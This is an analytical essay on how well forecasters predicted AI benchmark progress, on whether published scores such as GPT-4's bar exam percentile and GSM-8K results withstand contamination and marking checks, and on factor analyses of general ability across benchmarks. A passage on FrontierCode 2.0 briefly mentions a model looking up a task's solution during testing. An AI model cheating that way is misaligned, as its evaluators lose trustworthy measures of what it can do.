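More recent forecasts have been both too high and too low. AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict scores for the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the actual scores.

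| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

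These forecasters expected large gains and got two of the five almost exactly right. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and greatly underestimated it on Cybench. The reasons some of them wrote down help explain the errors. On Cybench, many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because these would suggest dangerous hacking ability. Others called the tasks hard without extending the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecast scores near 90% because they argued that benchmark scores approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb.

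A more sceptical panel made worse forecasts about a coding test. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI specialists and superforecasters, forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

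The experts did underestimate progress, but this result is poor evidence of how much, even though it looks like five years of expected progress in a few weeks. The set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the article, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while a score of 14% corresponds to about two. The top four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

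The panel's 2026 forecasts for time horizons also looked low by the spring. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR, which measures these horizons, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the predicted gain had occurred with more than seven months of the year left.

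Cotra fared no better on a similar question, although she had spent years warning others about conservative forecasts. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that the time-horizon forecast she made in mid-January looked clearly too low by early March.

### Does a surprise on a benchmark mean a surprise in general ability?

Some forecasters have cautiously drawn that inference. In a comment on *Personal forecasting retrospective*, one says that he moved his median date for transformative AI forward to around 2050, partly because the MATH result made him adjust his intuitions. A small adjustment seems right, because people need to correct their sense of what is hard when a system solves problems they thought were decades away from automation.

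A larger revision needs evidence from beyond the few benchmarks that produced the surprise. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. That review predates the 2022 surprises, so it can't refute them, but it is a reason not to treat MATH and MMLU as typical. In the Hypermind contest, resistance to altered pictures also improved more slowly than forecasters expected.

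Practical effects also do not always match benchmark scores. The AI Digest forecasters were close on several benchmarks, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Revenue is evidence that customers find the models useful, but it also depends on prices and sales, and public worry depends on many things besides what the models can do. Epoch AI says that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves enormous codebases and many things happening at once.

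A forecaster can expect models to approach top scores on every benchmark soon and still think that machines able to replace most workers are decades away, because people disagree about how far high test scores translate into the ability to do jobs. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The tournament also offers little help with long-range questions, since accuracy on its resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk.

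LEAP's experts have only modestly raised their expectations of AI's long-term impact. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-level scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Nobody can yet say whether those revisions were too small, because the forecasts are for 2040.

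### What fair scoring requires

A fair score for a forecast has to use the whole distribution. The median alone would give the same score to a forecaster who predicted 60% but gave 80% a decent chance and one who predicted 60% and ruled out 80%. The score also has to be compared with that of a simple baseline, such as no change or a continued trend, to show whether the forecaster did better.

The rules for scoring forecasts need to be firm before anyone makes them. In the 2023 round, a better method of choosing among GPT-4's solutions beat the official MATH record by about 10 points, but it used training data that the rules did not allow. Counting it would have turned Steinhardt's slight overestimate into an underestimate. Commenters on his review also disagreed about whether results obtained with a calculator or computer code should count. Cotra found that her prediction about AI getting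 a paper into a top mathematics journal was harder to score than she had assumed.

Comparing forecasters is fair only if they had the same information. OpenAI's o3 raised the starting score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, but AI Digest did not update its survey's reference figures until several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents used old numbers. An entrant in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament withdrew from the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

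## How far can published test scores be taken at face value?

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers used by many US states, and that this placed it near the 90th percentile of candidates. Later checks have supported the score fairly well, but not the percentile.

### Who was GPT-4 compared with?

OpenAI cited no source for the percentile. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles, so any percentile has to come from an unofficial chart. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for a chart that would produce OpenAI's figure. Katz and colleagues, who ran the exam for OpenAI, had mentioned in a footnote that they used a chart available online. The best-known charts come from Illinois, which had a similar exam of its own until it adopted the uniform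 one in July 2019. On the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

The February bar exam is unusual because most of its candidates failed in July and are trying again. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. Repeaters also score much lower. The median score is about 264 on the February chart and about 282 on the July chart. GPT-4's score is at roughly the 68th percentile on the July chart.

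Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeaters, so Martínez also estimated where GPT-4 would stand among people taking the exam for the first time. No chart exists for this group, and he had to build a distribution from published figures. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. First-time candidates average 143.8 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the essay marks to match, which gives an average total of 287.6. Martínez assumed that the totals follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and worked out its spread from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate:

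σ = (pass mark − mean) / z

Here σ is the standard deviation, and z is the point on a standard normal curve with the observed share of failures below it. His results imply a σ of about 34 points. GPT-4's score is 10.4 points above the mean, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which corresponds to the 62nd percentile. The table shows his estimates for each comparison group.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
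|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Some of his assumptions are open to question. Real scores may not follow a normal curve, New York may not be typical, and his estimates for the two halves of the exam use the spread of scores among all July candidates. But the overall estimate isn't very sensitive to the spread. With a standard deviation of 25 instead of 34, GPT-4 would be at about the 66th percentile. It falls so far below the 90th because the average first-time candidate scores only ten points less than it did.

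Among candidates who passed the bar exam, Martínez places GPT-4 at the 48th percentile in his abstract and the 45th in his results. The lower figure fits his other numbers better. In his model, 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and about 30% score below 270, the most common pass mark, so the share of passing candidates below GPT-4 is (62 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about 46%. Candidates who passed are the natural group for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, but candidates have little reason to aim much higher than a pass. A high percentile on the bar exam therefore means less than one on the LSAT, where extra points help people get into better law schools.

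GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 remains clear despite all of this. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, whereas OpenAI had put it at the 10th. The gap between the two models shrinks from 80 percentile points to about 60, but their scores still differ by 85 points, or 2.5 standard deviations on his curve.

### Were the essays marked fairly?

Martínez also checked the score itself by running GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions 50 times, with the original prompts and some extra settings. It answered 75.6% correctly, compared with the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had reported.

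The essay half is harder to check. Bar examiners are trained and mark essays with a detailed guide for each question. Before they start, they mark 30 practice essays blind to make sure they agree on the standard. Katz and colleagues reported no such guide. They compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" published by Maryland, and nobody outside the state's bar board knows what marks those answers received. Their graders were lawyers on the research team who had no reported training in bar exam marking and knew at first that they were marking GPT-4. The team later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks were the same or higher.

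Katz and colleagues had already accepted that essay marking varies somewhat. They argued that the Maryland answers and the use of several reviewers made it unlikely that their marks were wrong enough to change the finding that GPT-4 passed. Martínez agrees that the pass stands, since the essay marks would have to be 28 points too high to overturn it. Estimating a percentile requires much more precise marking. If the essay marks were nine points too high, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates on the essay half of the exam.

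The prompt also affects the score. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice half right when given only "Please answer the following question" and the question itself, and 79.5% when given tailored instructions and several solved examples. Those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates. On this half, that gap is larger than the change in GPT-4's percentile when it is compared with first-time candidates instead of February candidates.

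### Had the models already seen the questions?

None of these corrections deals with contamination. Developers commonly remove training passages that overlap with known benchmarks, but a search for matching words can miss a reworded test question. Because the training data is usually secret, outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the scores.

One way to check a published score is to write new questions that closely resemble the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM-8K, the school word problems on which GPT-4 scored 92.0%. They had people write new problems without help from language models, and kept 1,205 of them as a private test called GSM1k. If a model does much better on the old problems than on the new ones, it has probably learned something specific to the old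 ones.

This only works if the new problems are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues asked the writers for problems with the same number of steps as those in GSM-8K, and discarded some to match the size of the answers, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. Shown four old problems and one new one, people identified the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In another test, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier.

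The worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, as did several little-known models near the top of a public ranking. The leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT models, showed little or no drop. This is reassuring about GPT-4's result, because OpenAI had included some of GSM-8K's training questions in the model's training data. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop didn't mean that a model had only memorised answers.

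Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the old test, which tends to be higher if the model was trained on that text. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger drops. The relationship was moderate (r² = 0.36, using ranks), which suggests memorised questions are only part of the explanation. Developers may also have chosen training material or settings that happened to suit GSM-8K.

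A small drop doesn't show that a model's training data was clean. A strong model may have seen the old questions but also be able to solve new ones, and Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the leading models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept test questions away from that model alone. But this explanation works only when the questions are easy for the model. On a harder test, leaked questions could raise a leading model's score a great deal. The results are also from 2024, and small effects are hidden by sampling error, which is about 0.9 points for a model that scores 90% on the 1,205 problems.

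Another check is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its developer collected the training data, since the model can't have trained on questions that nobody had written yet. A lower score on the later questions suggests that the model had seen some of the earlier ones, but the later questions may simply be harder, as often happens when contest organisers change the style of their problems. Researchers can test for this by checking whether older models, for which both groups of questions are new, show the same drop. Zhang and colleagues checked their own work this way with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM-8K, and found almost no difference between the models' scores on the two sets. However, both models are weak at arithmetic, so their scores could not have revealed much about whether one set was harder.

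Rewriting existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. A researcher can reword a question and see whether the model does better on the original wording, or turn it into a template and fill in different numbers each time. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Srivastava and others that used templates and found signs of substantial contamination on the MATH benchmark, even among leading models. The reassuring result on school arithmetic may therefore not extend to competition mathematics. However, new numbers can make the arithmetic in a template harder, and the lower scores then look like contamination. Templates also fail to detect a model that has memorised the method for one particular problem, because it will pass every version of that problem.

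### When the test is wrong

Contamination makes a model look better than it is, but mistakes in the official answers usually make it look worse, and such mistakes are easy to make. Of the 2,108 problems first written for GSM1k, only 1,419 passed a check in which a second person solved each one without seeing the intended answer. The two people disagreed on the other third, although the problems needed only basic arithmetic. In some of these cases the second person must have been wrong, but a benchmark without this kind of check will probably contain a fair number of errors.

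Wrong official answers hurt strong models most. Suppose a share e of four-option questions have the wrong official answer, and a model picks the truly correct option with probability a. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, its expected score is

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/3

If 5% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time loses almost five points and scores about 90.3%, while one that is right 60% of the time loses just over two and scores about 57.7%. A perfect model would score 95%. A model that scores well above that has probably learned the wrong answers from a leaked copy of the test.

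Marking rules can also reject good work. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, raised the time limit for programs on SciCode, a scientific programming test, from 60 to 300 seconds because correct but slow programs were failing. In August it had replaced the models it uses to mark answers on several tests, and it reported that scores rose slightly as a result but rankings stayed much the same. Zhang and colleagues had people reread answers that their software might have rejected for an unusual format, and this made no major difference to their findings.

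Marking can be too generous as well. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the AI company Cognition's argument that ordinary coding benchmarks check only whether a program runs. People who maintain software also care whether a change is larger than necessary, fits the existing code and risks breaking something else. Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, gives a change no credit if it has a fault that would stop a maintainer accepting it, or if a scanner finds that the model looked up the solution. A model can cheat in this way even if the solution never leaked into its training data.

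The effects of different repairs to a benchmark are hard to separate. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis corrected faulty and ambiguous questions, which should raise scores. It also removed 600 questions it had already published, along with questions that had become too easy. Removing the easy questions should lower scores. The average score fell by two points, and the typical model's score by only 0.6. Because the changes were made together, we can't tell from these figures how much the faulty questions had lowered scores.

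### An index moves to private tests

Private questions are the most direct defence against contamination. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. Version 4.2, announced in September 2026, gave more weight to private tests "to prevent gaming" and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because it was saturated. In version 5, released on 27 October, tests with private questions or held-back answers make up 60% of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These tests are FrontierCode 2.0, AA-Omniscience, the physics test CritPt, and two tests of office work. Versions of all of them except FrontierCode already made up 45% of the index in September.

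Some models scored much lower on version 5 than on version 4.3.2. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Artificial Analysis' page on the latest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives that model 55 points and fourth place on version 4.3.2. It scored 46 on version 5. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 56 points before the change, according to kv.by's Russian-language news report *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Afterwards it had at most 50 and was outside the top five.

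| Model | Version 4.3.2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 56 | 50 or lower |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 55 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 55 or lower | 57 |

Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, had grown from 3 points to 12. That comparison counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot AI had not yet released it for download and planned to do so on 4 November. The gap between the leader and the best model that people could already download grew from 12 points to 26.

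IT之家 concludes that the new version squeezed out points that companies had gained by optimising for public questions. That may well be part of the explanation, but the details don't support it as the main one. The gap is widest on HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of a difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research tasks, and both of these tests are public. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the scores were 34% and 59%. With weights of 10% and 15%, the two tests account for

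0.10 × (68 − 37) + 0.15 × (59 − 34) ≈ 6.9

of the 12 points between the models. Terminal-Bench-Science may be too new for any of these models to have trained on it, in which case it works much like a private test. The same can't be said of HLE-Diamond, whose questions come from an older public exam.

Open-weight models' scores did not collapse on FrontierCode 2.0, where every task is private. IT之家 reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored much higher, at 46%. Muse Wonder Full is a closed model, so whatever lowered its score does not affect only open-weight models.

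The choice of tests is another likely cause. Version 5 dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. The two models that fell, Muse Wonder Full (1,857 points) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,846), had almost matched the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (1,866), on that test. GDPval-AA uses public tasks, so their high scores could reflect contamination or real skill at office work, and the index alone isn't enough to tell which.

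Harder questions also stretch the gaps between models. CritPt now has 70 problems, but the index uses only 40 of them, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On those 40, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a difference of 16 points. If both models could solve all of the other 30, the difference on the full set would be

16 × 40/70 ≈ 9 points

Leaving out the easy problems would then have nearly doubled the gap without any change in what either model can do.

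The best evidence for this stretching comes from single models run at different settings, which control how much effort the model puts into an answer. The gap between the lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points in the previous version to 29 in version 5 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Contamination is a poor explanation for this, because a model has seen the same training data at every setting. Long, careful work seems to raise scores more in version 5 than it did before, and models that are weaker at such work would fall further behind even if no company had trained on test questions.

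A smaller change to the index could lower a text-only model's score by up to 2.7 points. The earlier version used only text questions from the original exam, while HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images, which text-only models still have to answer. This can't explain the fall of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which accepts images.

Estimates of how far the Chinese and open-weight models trail therefore depend heavily on the tests used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that the gap between the top US and Chinese models almost closed during 2025, but it also warned about the reliability of benchmarks. Version 5 is a reason to be less sure that the gap had almost closed, but it doesn't show that the earlier scores were false. Measuring the effect of contamination would require a private equivalent of each old test, matched for difficulty as GSM1k was.

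Outsiders can't check private test questions for mistakes. The questions also aren't completely private, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers requires sending them there. Zhang and colleagues thought that developers don't usually train on such questions, but held back some extra problems in case they were wrong. They also promised to publish the whole test by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Other benchmark makers could also promise to publish their questions once the results no longer depend on secrecy, so that outsiders can look for mistakes.

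### Which errors distort the trend?

An error that affects two models equally has little effect on a comparison between them. Lenient essay marking, for example, would have raised the bar exam scores of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the gain is more trustworthy than either score. But the choice of comparison group affected GPT-4 much more than GPT-3.5. Martínez puts GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile among February candidates and the 62nd among first-time candidates, while GPT-3.5 is at about the 2nd in both groups. The February chart therefore exaggerated the gain in percentiles.

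Contamination is also likely to distort a trend, because it can grow with time. The longer a test has been public, the more copies and discussions of it there are on the web, and the more likely a new model is to have trained on them. Later models then get more help than earlier ones, which makes progress on an old benchmark look faster than it was. Wrong official answers and overly strict marking make progress look slower, especially near the top of the scale, where faults in the test may account for most of the remaining errors. On an old public benchmark with many faulty questions, the two effects can partly cancel out, and readers can't tell from the final score how large either one is.

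Scores from before and after a change to a test do not form a single trend. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index with 63 points. In October its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, led with 58, but Artificial Analysis had by then replaced several of the tests with harder ones, so the lower score does not mean that the newer model is worse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead with 65, which can also be compared only with scores from the same version of the index.

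The evidence that models improved in 2023 is much stronger than the evidence for exactly how much they improved. GPT-4 passed the bar exam by too wide a margin for doubts about the marking to plausibly change the result, and the GPT models did about as well on new arithmetic problems as on old ones. The percentiles are much less reliable, as are differences of a few points on any public test whose questions nobody has rewritten or rechecked.

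## Do models that improve in one field improve in the others?

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in law, calculus, medicine and programming. If gains usually occur together across fields, someone who can judge only a model's mathematics, and sees it improve, has some reason to expect better legal answers too. Otherwise, each field has to be tested separately.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 if they rise in perfect step, 0 if knowing one score is no help in guessing the other, and negative if high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. For n models it is

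1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E on a law test and B, A, C, E, D on a coding test. Four of them differ by one place between the tests, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Percentages and log-odds put models in the same order, so both give the same rank correlation.

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for every pair among 15 or 17 benchmarks (its page gives both numbers) and found a median of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. One paragraph on the page swaps those two figures, but only this order fits Epoch's statement that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.

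So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as another mathematics test would. But law and medicine don't have separate categories, so these figures are little evidence about them. Some pairs of benchmarks may also have as few as five models in common, and two unrelated rankings of five models will have a correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in 15.

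High correlations between benchmarks in every field make it hard to argue for a separate mathematical ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns at Oxford, sets out two checks that psychologists use to decide whether tests measure a distinct ability. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, which is called convergent validity. They should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography test, which is called discriminant validity. If they don't, the evidence supports only a general ability to do well on benchmarks. Epoch's benchmarks easily pass the check for convergent validity but only narrowly pass the check for discriminant validity.

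### Skills that rise together by coincidence

Correlations between benchmarks can be high even when the skills have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that AI companies have separate teams for chess and translation, and that nothing a team learns about one helps with the other. Four models come out each year, with these scores for chess and translation:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
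|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 35, 35 | 35, 25 | 25, 35 | 25, 25 |
| Second year | 55, 55 | 55, 45 | 45, 55 | 45, 45 |
| Third year | 75, 75 | 75, 65 | 65, 75 | 65, 65 |

Within any one year, the better chess players are no better at translation, and the correlation is exactly 0. Across all twelve models it is 0.91. The yearly averages of 30, 50 and 70 have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of about 267, and the differences within each year add another 25 on each test. Only the yearly rise is common to both tests, so the correlation is

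267 / (267 + 25) ≈ 0.91

Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. Its results for METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 is much more likely to rank them differently from other benchmarks.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on MMLU, GSM-8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. For each test, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below it. This would reduce the correlation in the chess example to zero. In Krakauer's data, all ten correlations between pairs of tests stayed positive, averaging 0.71. Nineteen models is a small sample, and most of the scores come from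 the developers' own reports, but release date alone clearly doesn't explain the pattern.

Model size, like release date, could explain why scores on different tasks are correlated, because larger models tend to do better at everything. Kearns studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 short tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and tracking objects that people swap. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. He then fitted a curve to predict each task's score from the number of parameters, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average fell to 0.48, so models that are good for their size at one task still tend to be good for their size at others.

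But size isn't quite the same kind of distortion as release date, because it is a real link between the fields. If a developer trains a larger model and gets better results in every field, one action has improved them all. Removing the effect of size from the data therefore answers a narrower question than most people are asking.

### One factor or several?

Seventeen benchmarks make 136 pairs, so researchers look for a few underlying dimensions that could produce all the correlations. The usual method is factor analysis. With a single factor, it assumes that each model's distance from the average on a test is

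score = loading × ability + remainder

A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores on many different tests. To look for one, researchers assume that each model has one number for its ability and each test has one loading, which is how strongly that ability affects the score. The rest of the score reflects whatever is peculiar to the test, such as confusing instructions. A computer finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations between test scores. If one ability doesn't reproduce them well enough, the researchers add another with its own loadings.

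Principal component analysis is a close relative. It looks for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, and makes no separate allowance for the remainder. Researchers then report the component's share of all the variation in the scores. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component accounts for 60% of the variance with five tests but 51% with forty, so shares from studies with different numbers of tests aren't directly comparable. In the chess and translation example, the share is 96%, although the two skills have no ability in common. A large first component therefore summarizes the correlations but can't explain where they come from.

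Researchers need a rule for how many factors to keep, because even random numbers produce some apparent patterns. A common rule is to shuffle the scores or generate random ones, then keep only the factors that are larger than those in the random data.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used factor analysis on models released between 2020 and early 2023, mostly from GPT-3's generation. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) chose its models from 3,862 on a public ranking, after removing near-duplicates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed scores published by Artificial Analysis. The table compares these studies with the two already described.

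| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors (33%, 31% and 17% of the variation) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor (66%) and a smaller one |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 | One dominant factor or two large ones, depending on the scale |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor (75%) |
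| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component (90%, or 77% without the trend over time) |

The studies disagree less than the table suggests. Burnell and colleagues called their three factors reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, which here means predicting the next piece of text. The correlations between the factors range from 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could underlie all three, as in the leading theory of human abilities. Their result is also uncertain, because it scored 0.70 on one standard index of how well the factors reproduce the data, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues attributed the low score to having only 29 models, and a second method designed for small samples gave a similar three-way split.

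Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac first tried to sort the tests into abilities known from research on people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. A general factor, together with a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, did fit. According to Krakauer, they prefer to call the general factor achievement rather than intelligence, because the tests mostly measure what a model has already learned.

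### Why the number of factors changes

Factor analysis can find an ability only if the models differ in it. If every model can write grammatical English, or none can do a certain kind of proof, that ability can't appear as a factor. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers with a rival evaluation method, argues that this is a serious problem for AI because the set of models changes so fast. The structure of human abilities stays much the same from one decade to the next, but a skill that separates language models in one year may be universal two years later.

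Some of the models Burnell and colleagues studied had only learned to predict text, while others had further training to follow instructions. The instruction-trained models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). A study would miss this contrast if all its models had been trained to follow instructions, or if it included no tests of raw text prediction.

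The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are said to measure with the ones their questions require, and found an overlap of 17% for MATH and no more than 40% for any of the 14. So if a mathematics test and a law test both require careful reading, their scores will correlate even if legal and mathematical skill are unrelated.

Even the scale used for scores can change the answer. When Kearns analysed plain percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. When he converted the percentages to log-odds, after allowing for guesses, and added the model's size to the analysis, he found two large factors instead, accounting for 41% and 36%. The change of scale seems to explain most of this difference, because he got almost the same split, 41% and 37%, when he made the conversion but left size out. The thesis presents the split mainly as a benefit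 of taking size into account, but the two large factors still correlate with size.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation on his five tests. Among seven released over the next six months, it accounted for 77%. He thinks companies at first followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, then began to specialise.

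That may be right, but the samples are tiny, and saturation could produce the same drop. Once most models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are small and due more to chance, which lowers the correlations. Krakauer tested for additional factors and found none in any period with enough data to check. For the period since September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived, he has complete scores on four of the tests for only four models.

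He also reports evidence of trade-offs between skills. After he subtracted the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between tests turned negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this effect. The five tests have almost equal weight in the component, so subtracting it removes roughly each model's average, and a model above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH scores correlated with scores on GPQA Diamond's science questions (0.59), and GSM-8K's school arithmetic correlated with HumanEval's programming (0.53), which may point to two narrower abilities.

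The ADeLe Team instead defines the abilities in advance. Its method uses 18, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of various sciences, and rates how much of each a question demands. A model's profile then records how its success rate falls as each demand rises. The team tested the method on 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and on kinds of task it hadn't used to build the profiles. Given one question that a model had answered correctly and one that it had answered incorrectly, the method predicted a higher chance of success on the first 73% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team was testing its own method, and the models are now old, but the results show that a profile can predict performance on unfamiliar tasks.

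### One ability, or separate work on each?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why so much of the variation in benchmark scores lies along one dimension. In what it calls the deep world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and each must be improved separately. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers fund work on all of them.

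Psychologists have had a similar argument for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general intelligence explained the pattern. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small abilities, with a lot of overlap between tests.

In the history of AI, gains have sometimes stayed within one field and sometimes carried over to others. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text from the web, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

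Epoch's own evidence is a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights. Models scored high on a much weaker second component if they were good at operating a computer over many steps but poor at understanding images and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last.

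Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer work, and its models became very good at them without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because if one ability governed performance in every field, their mathematics should have improved too.

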